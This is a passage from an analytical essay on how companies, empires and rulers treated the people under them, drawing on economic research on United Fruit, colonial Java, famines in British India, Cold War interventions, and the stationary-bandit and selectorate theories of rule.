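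*Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) compares households on either side of a stretch of the company's land border that the government redrew in 1904 to settle a dispute. The new line followed a river except where it would have cut through existing plots, so whether a place fell inside depended largely on old property lines. Between 1973 and 2011, households inside were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor than households just outside, in a region where 48 percent were poor on average. (A household counts as poor if it lacks adequate housing, sanitation, schooling or earning capacity.) The gap was widest in 1973, and just over half of it had closed by 2011, 27 years after the company left.

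United Fruit built hospitals, roads and schools, and sometimes spent twice as much per pupil or patient as the government did. According to its own reports, it did this because workers kept leaving to earn good money picking coffee during the harvest. In 1925 the company's staff wrote that it must "take an interest in our people if we may hope to retain their services". Areas where workers had better alternatives in 1973 also had less poverty decades later, which fits this explanation.

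The logic is simple enough to put in numbers:

pay needed to keep a worker = best outside offer − cost of leaving

If a coffee farm offers a worker 10 and leaving would cost him 2, the company has to provide wages and services worth at least 8. If leaving costs 6, it can get away with 4. And if armed sentries will hunt him down, it hardly needs to pay him at all. (The amounts are invented.)

Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a much fuller model of the same trade-off. They estimate that United Fruit raised welfare in Costa Rica as a whole by 2.9 percent, but would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. Those percentages depend on assumptions about how people value schools and wages, and on how accurately the model predicts a situation that never occurred. The link between mobility and investment is better supported, and Méndez and Van Patten (2022), the published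 version, kept it as a main result.

The company also started in an unusually empty region. Only 545 people lived on Costa Rica's whole Caribbean coast in 1864, so the company had to attract workers from elsewhere. Leopold's companies, by contrast, could coerce the people who already lived in the Congo.

United Fruit was not inherently kinder than other companies, and it had less need to compete for workers where it could call on a friendly army. When its workers in Colombia went on strike in 1928, the army fired on a crowd of them in the town of Ciénaga. The general in command admitted to 47 deaths, while other estimates exceed 1,000. The company also lobbied Washington against Guatemala's elected government before the 1954 coup.

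### Were American coal towns as bad as their reputation?

Mining companies in the United States often owned every house and shop in a town, and many advanced wages in scrip, private money for use at the company store. Price Fishback's *Soft Coal, Hard Choices* (1992), which covers 1890 to 1930, found that few miners were trapped by debt and that miners changed jobs often. Prices at company stores were usually close to those at other shops in the same districts, and miners used scrip mostly to draw wages before payday. Fishback concluded that the popular account, in which miners fell so deep into debt that they could never leave, was exaggerated.

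Hundreds of mines competed for labour, so an operator that overcharged for food or rent had to offer higher wages or lose men to other mines. This gave miners some protection even though their employer was also their landlord and grocer. The protection was weaker in recessions, when other mines weren't hiring, and for families, who found it harder to move than single men did.

It also didn't help miners who wanted to stay and bargain. When they went on strike, companies could evict them from their homes the same week. At Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, National Guard soldiers and company guards attacked a camp of evicted strikers and burned it. About twenty people died, including eleven children. State troops took part in the attack, so the existence of a government outside the company didn't guarantee protection.

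### Did forced labour leave Java richer?

The Dutch colonial government, which had taken over the East India Company's possessions after the company failed, ran Java's export farming as a state monopoly. Under the Cultivation System, which began around 1830, it forced peasants to grow sugar, coffee and other crops and paid them well below the market price. At the system's height, its profits supplied between a third and a half of the Dutch government's revenue.

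Sugar cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch built 94 sugar factories close to the fields. In *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, Dell and Olken (2018) studied how places near those factories are doing today. Factories had to be near rivers and far enough apart for each to have its own cane fields, but many other arrangements would have worked equally well. Dell and Olken generated 1,000 of these alternatives and compared areas around the real factories with areas around the hypothetical ones. People within a few kilometres of a real factory now consume about 10 percent more than people over ten kilometres away. They are also better educated and less likely to work in farming.

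The Dutch sugar factories needed roads and railways, and other industries grew up around them. Villages that the Dutch forced to grow cane also ended up with more schools, possibly because they had more public land to help pay for them. The Congo's rubber companies built little of this kind, since processing the rubber only meant cutting it into cubes and drying it, and boats could carry it down the rivers.

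Many of the people who did the work died before they could benefit from it. De Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma (2022), in *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism*, compared yearly death rates across Java's provinces from 1834 to 1879. For every 1,000 additional forced workers in 1840, about 30 more people died. Labourers slept in crowded, dirty quarters where infections spread, and some had too little time to grow rice. The government also restricted travel, so few could legally move to a province with lighter demands.

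Officials might have demanded more labour, or less, in places that were already unhealthy. De Zwart and colleagues therefore predicted the demand for labour from world coffee and sugar prices, which were unrelated to health in any particular province. They estimate that deaths in the late 1870s would have been 10 to 30 percent higher if the government had not been dismantling the system. The island had nearly 20 million people by then, so at the 1840 death rate of 22 per thousand, even a 10 percent increase would have meant more than 40,000 additional deaths a year.

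Both results can be true. Dell and Olken compare places within colonised Java at least 130 years after the factories opened, and a household survey can only reach the descendants of people who survived. Their finding is good evidence that the investments lasted, but it isn't evidence that the system was good for the generation that lived under it, or that Java needed forced labour to get railways and schools.

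### What separated the better cases from the worst?

| Case | Could people leave? | Was there a rival employer or buyer? | Who could overrule those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banda Islands | Only by fleeing under attack | English and Asian traders, until the company shut them out | Directors in Amsterdam, many months away by ship |
| Bengal | Some fled, but hunger was widespread | Few during the famine | Parliament, which stepped in three years later |
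| Congo concessions | Companies forced them to stay | None inside the concessions | Leopold, who shared the profits |
| Java | The government restricted travel | Few, under a state monopoly on exports | The Dutch parliament, which phased the system out from the 1860s |
| United Fruit in Costa Rica | Yes, and many did | Coffee farms | An independent government |
| American coal towns | Yes, though moving was costly | Hundreds of other mines | Courts and governments, which sometimes backed the owners |

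People did best where they could leave and another employer wanted them. The Costa Rican evidence is the most useful because it includes variation within one company and one country. The rest of the evidence comes from six cases, most of which differ in several ways at once, so it can't show how much the ability to leave mattered by itself.

People's ability to turn to alternatives also depended on who controlled armed force, because a company with an army can take those alternatives away. Coen attacked Banda because the islanders had found other buyers, and the rubber companies treated migration as an offence. United Fruit had no such power in Costa Rica, where the government even barred it from buying land on the far side of the 1904 border. Workers there were free to pick coffee instead partly because the company did not control the state.

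That state must be willing as well as able to act. Courts could break up Standard Oil because the judges had no share in its profits. In the Congo, King Leopold II had the most authority over the companies and was also their largest shareholder. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908, after years of pressure from foreign governments and campaigners. In Java, the Dutch treasury relied on the proceeds, and its officials had reason to hide the harm. In January 1850, soon after a famine in his province, the Resident of Semarang dismissed news of it as "wildly exaggerated and completely untrue".

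## How did people fare under dominant powers?

People under a dominant power often have no vote in its government. The Javanese, for example, had no vote in the Dutch parliament, which could end forced farming in Java. Some scholars argue that people in this position still benefit, because only a dominant state can maintain peace and keep trade open. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each held this kind of power over other countries and used it in very different ways.

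### What can a dominant power provide?

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. In his view, a country had to keep buying other countries' goods in bad times, lend to them and rescue failing banks. Britain could no longer afford to, and the United States raised its tariffs in 1930. By early 1933 the value of world trade had fallen by about two-thirds. Robert Gilpin made a similar argument about security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He thought that a dominant state enforces rules that suit it, and that other states mostly go along until one of them grows strong enough to challenge it. Political scientists call such arguments hegemonic stability theory.

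Suppose it costs 100 a year to keep the seas free of pirates, and safe seas are worth 300 to all countries together. A state that receives 40 percent of the benefit gains 120, so it will pay the whole cost by itself. If ten equal states gain 30 each, none of them will. (The numbers are invented.)

But a navy that can stop pirates can also collect tribute. In this example, the other countries gain 180 from safe seas. If the dominant state charges them 100, they are still better off, but if it charges 250, they would be better off with the pirates. Kindleberger's argument explains why a dominant power would provide order, but not how much of the benefit the others would keep.

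The history of trade fits the theory only loosely. Britain dominated world finance and shipping until 1914, yet most of continental Europe raised its tariffs from the late 1870s. Trade also kept growing after the American share of the world economy fell in the 1960s and 1970s. Some countries had no choice about whether to open their markets. British officials set India's tariffs until after the First World War and kept them low partly to help Lancashire's cotton mills.

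### Is a world with one great power peaceful?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no military equal. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that a world with one dominant power would be peaceful. Contests for leadership had caused many of the worst wars, and no state could now hope to win one. Weaker states would find it safer to side with the United States, which had its own reasons to calm regional disputes.

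Nuno Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, replied that a single great power would fight often. A small state that refuses to accommodate it has no other great power for protection, as Cuba once had the Soviet Union. The small state may then take risks to improve its position, which can lead to war with the dominant state. If the dominant state withdraws from world affairs instead, the others may fight among themselves. Monteiro agreed that great powers would not fight each other, but he counted the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. That period made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

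Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called this a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He argued that the world after 1990 was more peaceful than at any time since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of deaths or the chance that any one person would die in a war. He also admitted that his earlier theory covered only the major powers and worked only if the dominant state chose to provide security.

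Wohlforth's measures are closer to welfare, because the average person's risk of dying in a war matters more than how many years one country spends fighting. It is less clear that American dominance lowered that risk, because the major powers also avoided fighting each other directly between 1953 and 1989, when there were two superpowers. Nuclear weapons gave them a strong reason to. Peace among the major powers also didn't protect everybody. In 1994 Rwanda's government and its militias killed at least half a million people while the United States stayed out. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan killed hundreds of thousands of people, few of whom had any say in American policy.

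Monteiro writes that his theory applies only to a great power that cannot control every other state's behaviour abroad. No state has ever had that much control, so the debate about the 1990s can't show how a state would use it.

### Did Europe gain from the fall of Rome?

Dominance might also slow progress, which would be hard to notice within one lifetime. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe eventually grew rich because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire, which had governed more than three-quarters of Europe's people. After the western empire fell in the fifth century, rival states, cities and churches competed for merchants, soldiers and inventors. A writer banned by one ruler could publish under another, and Columbus went to Spain after Portugal turned him down. Scheidel's main comparison is China, which new dynasties repeatedly reunited. There, a single government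 could end the great ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century.

Skeletons provide some evidence that ordinary people were no worse off without the Roman Empire. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) found that average heights in Europe stagnated under Roman rule and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries, after the empire collapsed in the west. But fewer people were sharing the land by then, so the increase may have had little to do with politics.

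Scheidel's larger claim is hard to test because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Cheap British coal, high wages and overseas colonies are rival explanations, and they may all have contributed. Imperial rule also didn't stop China from inventing printing and gunpowder. The finding that self-governing medieval cities produced more notable artists and scientists supports one step in his argument, that independent places attract and develop talent.

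Competition between European states was also extremely violent. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps 5 million people or more in the seventeenth century. The same rivalry drove Europeans to conquer other continents, and their ships carried about 12.5 million enslaved Africans towards the Americas. Even if Scheidel is right about the long run, many of the people harmed by this competition died before they could benefit from Europe's progress.

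### How did Britons and Indians fare under one empire?

In the 1880s, life expectancy at birth was about 45 in England and Wales. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) puts it at just under 27 in India, which the British Crown had governed since 1858. By 1911 it had passed 50 in England and Wales, but in India it averaged only 22 between 1911 and 1920, a decade that included the influenza pandemic of 1918. Indian output per person rose by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, so national income figures did not show this decline.

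Britain was already richer than India when the Crown took over, so the gap between them doesn't measure the harm of British rule. A comparison within India gets a little closer. Britain left about a third of the subcontinent to Indian princes, who ran their own states but accepted British control of foreign policy. Between 1848 and 1856, it annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) uses these accidents of succession to compare similar places. After independence, areas that Britain ruled directly had fewer schools, health centres and roads than areas it left to princes. Both kinds of area were under British dominance, so the comparison can't show how India would have fared without it.

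Famine was the most extreme harm. The table gives the four worst famines under the Crown after 1870.

| Famine | Areas hit hardest | Immediate cause | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876–78 | South and west | Drought | 4–10 million |
| 1896–97 | Much of the country | Drought | 1 million to over 5 million |
| 1899–1900 | West and centre | Drought | 1–4.5 million |
| 1943–44 | Bengal | Wartime food purchases, inflation and a poor harvest | 1.8–3 million |

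Most famine victims died of disease. Dyson (1993), in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, found that deaths in the drought famines usually peaked about a year after the rains failed, when new rains brought malaria to people already weakened by hunger. Amartya Sen had estimated 3 million deaths in the Bengal famine from records for the western part of the province. When Dyson and Arup Maharatna applied Sen's method to rediscovered records for all of Bengal, they got 1.8 to 1.9 million, or 2.1 million after allowing for the downward trend in death rates.

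### Did British policy cause the famines?

Nobody disputes that drought began the famines of the late nineteenth century, but there is disagreement about why it killed so many people. Tirthankar Roy points out in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* that 1877 was the driest year between 1871 and 1978, with rainfall 30 percent below normal.

In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), Mike Davis blamed the government for the famines' death toll. Officials believed in free markets, so they let merchants export grain during the famines. They also kept collecting taxes and made hungry people do heavy labour for tiny rations. Sir Richard Temple's career illustrates Davis's case. When drought struck Bihar in 1873, Temple's administration imported 450,000 tons of rice from Burma, and there was "little or no mortality", according to Wikipedia's *Bihar famine of 1873–74*. His superiors criticised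 the expense. Three years later the government sent him to southern India, where millions died in another famine. There he cut the daily ration for men on relief works to about a pound of grain.

In *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), a reply to a critic on the blog Developing Economics, Roy argues that the state lacked the capacity to help because it had little money, poor information and no good understanding of cholera, and because upper castes kept poor people away from clean wells. He also objects that we can't know what officials were thinking. His main argument, in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016), is that a good theory has to explain both why famines happened and why they stopped. Major drought famines ended around 1900, but British rule lasted until 1947, so he concludes that colonialism can't have been the cause.

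That argument proves less than Roy suggests. A government can cause a famine and later change its policies, as the Chinese Communist Party did in the early 1960s without giving up any power. The relief effort of 1873–74 also shows that the British could sometimes prevent mass death when they chose to pay for it. Relief was harder in the later drought because it affected more than twice as many people over a much larger area. But limited capacity doesn't explain why the government collected taxes from starving districts or cut the rations of people it was already feeding.

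A shortage of food was probably not the main problem in 1876–78. Jean Drèze (1988), in *Famine Prevention in India*, reports that most observers at the time thought India had enough grain in total, but farm labourers lost their wages when the fields dried up and could not afford to buy it. He is less sure there was enough in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when crops failed across most of the country and stocks were already low. Continued exports show that somebody with money could have bought more grain, but not that there was enough for everyone.

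Better transport probably helped to end the drought famines. *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2010) found that poor rains were less likely to lead to famine in districts with a railway. It doesn't show whether trains helped mainly by bringing in grain, carrying relief supplies or letting people leave to find work. Stuart Sweeney is more sceptical in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, because grain prices still rose sharply during famines and the railways did little to reduce poverty. *Famines in Late Nineteenth-Century India* (Sourabh and Myllyntaus, 2015) notes that trains also took grain to the ports for export.

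The government's spending priorities may also have mattered. By 1902 it had spent £226 million on railways and only £24 million on irrigation, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads*. In *Famines in India* (2021), Roy argues that these famines came from a shortage of water even more than of food, which would make the neglect of irrigation more serious. But he notes elsewhere that canals worked best in the north, where melting snow fed the rivers, and were less useful on the dry southern plateau.

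Relief also improved. In the 1880s the government had adopted Famine Codes, which told officials how to recognise a famine and when to open public works. In 1905–06 crops failed on more than half the sown land in Bombay province, and output fell to about a quarter of normal. Yet the death rate dropped from over 40 per thousand in the preceding years to between 32 and 35. Dyson suggests that dry weather reduced plague, while Maharatna attributes much of the drop to early and generous relief.

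Government decisions contributed to the Bengal famine of 1943, which can't be blamed on drought or a lack of railways. The army had removed rice and boats from the coast to keep them from Japanese invaders, and the authorities bought up food for soldiers and city workers while prices soared. Roy accepts that attitudes mattered more than capacity in this case, but he blames Bengal's elected ministers, who denied that there was a famine. They share the blame, but only a minority of adults could vote for them, and the British governor had forced out the previous chief minister in March 1943. The War Cabinet in London, which controlled the ships that could have brought grain, refused most of India's requests. Lord Wavell, who became viceroy that October, ordered the army to distribute food, which it could have done months earlier.

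### Did British rule kill 165 million people?

Sullivan and Hickel estimate that India had either 50 million or 165 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920 or 1881 and 1920, depending on what counts as a normal death rate. Their method is

excess deaths = (actual death rate − normal death rate) × population × years

From 1891 to 1900, India's death rate averaged 44.6 per thousand people a year. If the 1880s rate of 37.2 was normal, there were 7.4 excess deaths per thousand each year, or 21 million over the decade in a population of about 285 million. If the normal rate was instead 27.2, the average in England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, there were about 49 million excess deaths.

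The larger total depends on the assumption that India without British rule would have been as healthy as early modern England. Sullivan and Hickel justify this with research by the economist Robert Allen, who found similar living standards in the two countries around 1600. Similar wages don't imply similar death rates, since India had far more malaria and cholera. Roy also doubts the wage records, which mostly come from northern India and contain little information about who earned the money or for what work. He points out that India's population had barely grown before British rule, which suggests death rates were already high.

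These figures also include every death above the normal rate, not just deaths from famine, as Hickel and Sullivan explain in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*. They cite a figure of some 20 million deaths for the influenza of 1918 alone, nearly all of the 21 million excess deaths in their lower estimate for 1911–20. Hunger probably made the influenza deadlier in India, but the virus also killed tens of millions of people elsewhere.

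Neither number therefore measures the effect of British rule. The higher one relies on a comparison with a healthier India than anyone can show would have existed. The lower one includes deaths from a pandemic as if British rule had caused them, but it also uses the 1880s as a baseline, when Britain had already ruled much of India for a century, so it could miss harm that had become permanent by then. The evidence for millions of preventable famine deaths is much stronger than the evidence for either total.

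### Did famine stop with independence?

India has had no famine that killed millions since British rule ended in 1947. But Drèze also lists very few famines between 1901 and 1943, even though food production per person was falling. Death rates had also begun to fall before independence. Roy puts them at 42 to 50 per thousand for 1911–21 and about 25 for 1941–51.

Independent India came close to disaster in 1966–67, when drought struck Bihar and its neighbours after a terrible national harvest the year before. The official count of 2,353 deaths from starvation is certainly too low because it leaves out people who died of disease after hunger weakened them. India got through partly with American wheat. The United States sent roughly a fifth of its wheat crop in 1966, but President Lyndon Johnson approved the shipments a little at a time because he wanted India to reform its farming and was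 annoyed by its criticism of the Vietnam War.

In Maharashtra in 1970–73, India relied mainly on its own relief works. These followed principles in the colonial Famine Codes, but opposition politicians and protesters pressed the state government to apply those principles on a huge scale. Drèze thinks this relief system was crucial, because there was hardly more food per person than before and labourers in dry regions were still extremely poor. Campaigns against malaria and smallpox in the 1950s and 1960s also helped by making the epidemics that followed failed harvests less deadly.

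Bangladesh, which had also been part of British India, fared worse. A famine there in 1974 killed at least tens of thousands of people and perhaps more than a million. Floods and inflation were the main causes, but the United States had also delayed food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. India and Bangladesh were independent by then, but in an emergency their people still depended partly on decisions in Washington.

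### How did the United States treat weaker countries?

The United States had complete control of Japan and part of Germany after 1945, and both later became rich democracies. At first, though, it ordered its forces in Germany not to rebuild the economy, and official rations in the American and British zones sometimes fell close to 1,000 calories a day. The United States changed course in 1947, when it wanted a strong Western Europe to resist the Soviet Union. In Japan, the occupiers gave women the vote, broke up large landholdings and controlled epidemics. Life expectancy there rose by about nine years between 1947 and 1951, though much of that was recovery from the war.

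Guatemala fared much worse. In 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) organised the overthrow of President Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken unused land from United Fruit. Military rulers reversed the reform. About 200,000 people died or disappeared in the civil war that followed from 1960 to 1996. A truth commission backed by the United Nations attributed 93 percent of the abuses it documented to the state and its allies. The coup removed an elected government that might have avoided all of this, though it didn't make all of it inevitable.

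In Indonesia, the army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66, most of them suspected communists. American officials knew about the massacres as they happened and made no serious effort to stop them. They gave the army money and radio equipment, and an embassy official supplied lists of Communist Party members. The army had its own reasons for the killing and would probably have gone ahead without this help, so we can't say how many deaths the United States caused.

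*The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America* (Absher, Grier and Grier, 2024) compared what happened in Ecuador, Brazil, Chile, Bolivia and Panama after CIA-sponsored regime change with a prediction of what would have happened without it. Five years later, income per person was on average 10 percent lower than predicted, and freedom of expression, civil liberties and the rule of law were 20 to 35 percent lower.

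They also report that democracy scores were almost 200 percent lower. A drop that large is possible because the scale runs from −10 to 10, so a fall from 4 to −4 is a drop of 200 percent. Before the interventions, these countries had been richer and freer than others in the region that had coups without the CIA, which makes it less likely that they were simply the worst-run countries to begin with. But there are only five cases, and in at least one, Brazil, an economic crisis was already under way.

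*Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy* (2008), by William Easterly, Shanker Satyanath and Daniel Berger, uses declassified records of CIA and KGB operations to estimate how interventions affected democracy. It finds that American and Soviet interventions were about equally harmful, and that each reduced democracy by roughly a third. The estimate covers only operations to install or support particular leaders, so it leaves out successes such as the occupation of Japan. In the operations it does cover, the fact that the American government answered to voters at home did little for people in the countries where it intervened.

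### How different was Soviet control of Eastern Europe?

By 1949 the Soviet Union had helped local communists set up one-party states across most of Eastern Europe. The economist Paul Marer estimated that in the early years of its dominance it took about $14 billion from the region, close to what the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. Most of it came from East Germany, through reparations and other transfers.

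By the 1970s the Soviet government was selling oil to its Eastern European allies well below the world price, and East Germans and Czechs lived better than most Soviet citizens. Dominance doesn't always enrich the people of the dominant state. Eastern Europeans still fell behind their western neighbours. Czechoslovakia was only a little poorer than Austria before the Second World War, but by 1989 its income per person was little more than half of Austria's, according to Angus Maddison's estimates. Central planning probably caused most of this gap, and local communists might have introduced it without Soviet pressure, as they did in Yugoslavia.

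The American and Soviet systems in Europe differed most clearly in what happened when a country tried to leave. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, which they did. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, the Soviet Union sent in tanks and crushed the uprising. About 2,500 Hungarians died and 200,000 fled the country. The United States was less tolerant closer to home, and in 1954 it organized a coup that overthrew Guatemala's elected president.

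### Why didn't the United States use its nuclear monopoly?

From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. No other modern state has held such a large lead in a decisive weapon, and the United States did not use its lead to conquer any country.

The United States first proposed, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to destroy its atomic bombs once a system of international control was running. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspected every country, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Soviet negotiators wanted the Americans to disarm first and objected to the inspections, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

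Others wanted to use the nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued for several years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

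The United States held back partly because it had very few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. A team of specialists needed around two days to assemble each one, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people, but would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Because the Soviet Union was stronger on land, Monteiro doesn't count these years as a period with one great power.

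Domestic politics also limited the government. Soldiers protested in early 1946 because they were not getting home fast enough, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. A war of conquest would have required the government to call many of them back.

Moral objections limited American use of nuclear weapons, but not absolutely. President Harry Truman approved the bombing of Hiroshima, and a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. The two attacks killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his permission, and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing "all those kids". In 1950 NSC-68, a secret policy paper, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also doubted that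 such an attack would work.

The years just after the American nuclear monopoly are better evidence of restraint. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 5, and Chinese troops were driving American forces back in Korea. Truman still didn't use the bombs. But an attack would have exposed Western Europe to invasion. No American president has had to decide whether to use a weapon that could disarm every rival at once with little risk to his own side.

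## Why did some rulers treat their subjects better than others?

Truman's government held back from a war of conquest partly because it would have lost money, soldiers and public support. Rulers face similar limits in how they treat their own subjects, since even a dictator needs people to pay taxes and carry out orders. According to one theory, a dictator protects people because he taxes them. According to another, he looks after only the supporters who keep him in power, and according to a third, he makes concessions when he fears revolt. Each theory explains some famous cases but not others.

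### Why would a bandit protect his victims?

Warlords ruled much of China in the 1920s, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. Olson (1993) tried to explain why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, and people soon stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down can rob the same people every year, so he gets more in the long run by taking only part of the harvest and keeping other thieves away. Olson compared this "stationary bandit" to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

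This protection depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. Suppose a farmer owns an ox worth 100, and the ruler collects 10 a year in tax on what it produces. A ruler who expects to last thirty years will collect 300 if he leaves the ox alone. One who expects to last five years will collect only 50, so he gains more by seizing the ox. (The numbers are invented and ignore interest.) Olson thought this gave subjects a good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". For the same reason, hereditary rule could be useful to them, though a king's son is rarely the best person for the job.

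The Congo's rubber companies fit the theory well, because they expected their business to end soon and had little reason to preserve the workforce. Mobutu is harder to explain, because he ruled Zaire for a long time and still left it poorer, though he may never have felt secure. We rarely know how long a ruler expected to last, so it is easy to explain any bad ruler afterwards by assuming that he felt insecure.

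Stalin and Mao are even harder to explain. Both ruled until they died, yet both let millions of the peasants who fed their economies starve. Olson pointed out that dictators' pursuit of military power takes far more from their subjects than building palaces does, but a ruler who wants a large army also needs living peasants to pay for it. Stalin and Mao seem to have cared more about controlling the countryside and industrialising quickly than about the income they could collect over a lifetime.

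### How much would a selfish ruler leave his subjects?

In 1996 Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned the stationary bandit into a mathematical model. A simple version is

output = (1 − *t*) × *A* × √*G*

where *t* is the tax rate, *G* is what the ruler spends on public goods such as roads and courts, and *A* is how productive people are. Potential output is *A*√*G*, but taxes discourage work, so people produce only the share 1 − *t* of it. The square root means that each extra unit of public spending adds less than the one before. The ruler keeps whatever tax he doesn't spend:

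ruler's income = *t*(1 − *t*)*A*√*G* − *G*

The term *t*(1 − *t*) is highest at *t* = 0.5, so he taxes at 50 percent no matter how productive his subjects are. His income is then *A*√*G*/4 − *G*, which is highest when √*G* = *A*/8.

With *A* = 20, the ruler spends 6.25 on public goods. Potential output is 50, but people produce 25, and he takes half in tax. After paying for the public goods he has 6.25 left, and his subjects keep 12.5. He would gain nothing by taxing them more heavily, since a tax rate of 60 percent would bring in 12 instead of 12.5.

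Now suppose that people's labour becomes nearly worthless and *A* falls tenfold, to 2. The ruler spends only 0.0625 on public goods, and his subjects keep 0.125, a hundredth of their earlier income. Even with the same roads and schools, they would produce only a tenth as much. But the ruler also cuts his spending to a hundredth of what it was, because most of it would no longer pay for itself in taxes, and this reduces output by another factor of ten.

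An elected government that lived off the same taxes would also leave people with far less when *A* is low. If it spent all its revenue on public goods, the tax rate that left people with the most would be 25 percent. They would keep 42.2 when *A* is 20 and only 0.42 when *A* is 2. The two governments differ much more if they have another source of income. If the selfish ruler has an oil field that earns 100 a year, his tax rate and public spending stay the same. His subjects still keep 0.125 while he has just over 100, whereas an elected government could share the oil money.

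The example assumes that the ruler wants only money, expects to rule indefinitely and spends nothing on staying in power. His subjects can't leave, rebel or vote, and he can't force them to work. Everyone pays the same flat tax. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) notes that the 1996 model also held the supply of labour fixed. When McGuire let people choose how much to work, a selfish ruler sometimes invested more than a benevolent one, to make up for some of the output lost to his own taxes.

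Letting people elect a local government under such a ruler might not help them either. Azfar and McGuire (2001) showed in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that a local democracy with full power to tax and spend would choose to do neither, because the ruler's taxes are already too high. In the example with *A* = 20, a local tax of 1 percent would pay for slightly better roads but leave people with about 12.2 instead of 12.5.

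### Does it help if more people share power?

People who hold power may also earn a living in the economy they tax. If high taxes shrink that economy, their own earnings fall, so they have a reason to tax less. The table applies this to the example with *A* = 20. The last column includes the ruling group's own earnings.

| Who governs | Tax rate | Spent on public goods | Taken by those in power | After-tax earnings |
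|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler with no earnings of his own | 50% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| A group with a quarter of all earnings | 33% | 11.1 | 3.7 | 29.6 |
| A group with a third or more | 25% | 14.1 | 0 | 42.2 |

Once the ruling group earns a third of total income, it does best by taking nothing for itself and choosing the same policy as an elected government. The threshold depends on the example, but the general result, according to Azfar and McGuire, is that a broad enough ruling group will treat people without political power as well as it treats itself.

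South Africa under apartheid shows how badly this prediction can fail. White people earned around 70 percent of the country's income in 1970, yet their government spent roughly ten times as much on a white pupil as on a Black one. It could do this because real governments can build schools for some people and not others, whereas public goods in the model benefit everyone.

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argue that rulers who depend on more supporters have more reason to provide benefits that everyone shares. They call everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader the selectorate, and the supporters he needs to stay in power the winning coalition. Suppose a ruler has $1 million to spend on staying in power, and a clean-water project at that price would be worth $50 to each person in the country.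 If he depends on 100 officers, he can give them $10,000 each, and they will prefer the cash. If he depends on 100,000 voters, he can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the water. Everyone else then gets clean water too, although he built the project only to please his supporters.

The size of the selectorate, the group from which a ruler can draw his supporters, also matters. If a ruler needs a few hundred supporters and could recruit them from millions of party members, a supporter who helps overthrow him will probably have no place under the next ruler. His supporters will therefore stay loyal for less money, and he can keep more for himself.

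Leopold II needed a parliament's support in Belgium and almost nobody's in the Congo, and he treated the two populations very differently. His character can't explain the difference, because he ruled both. Racism and the price of rubber might, so his case doesn't prove that the number of supporters he needed was decisive.

The statistical evidence is also disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the original tests had not properly separated the size of the winning coalition from other features of democracy, and most of the results disappeared when they corrected this. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests that supported their theory. The broad claim that rulers favour the people they depend on seems right to me, but it is less useful for explaining why dictatorships with equally small coalitions differ,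 or why China's government took less grain after 1961 without sharing power more widely.

### When does fear of revolt help people?

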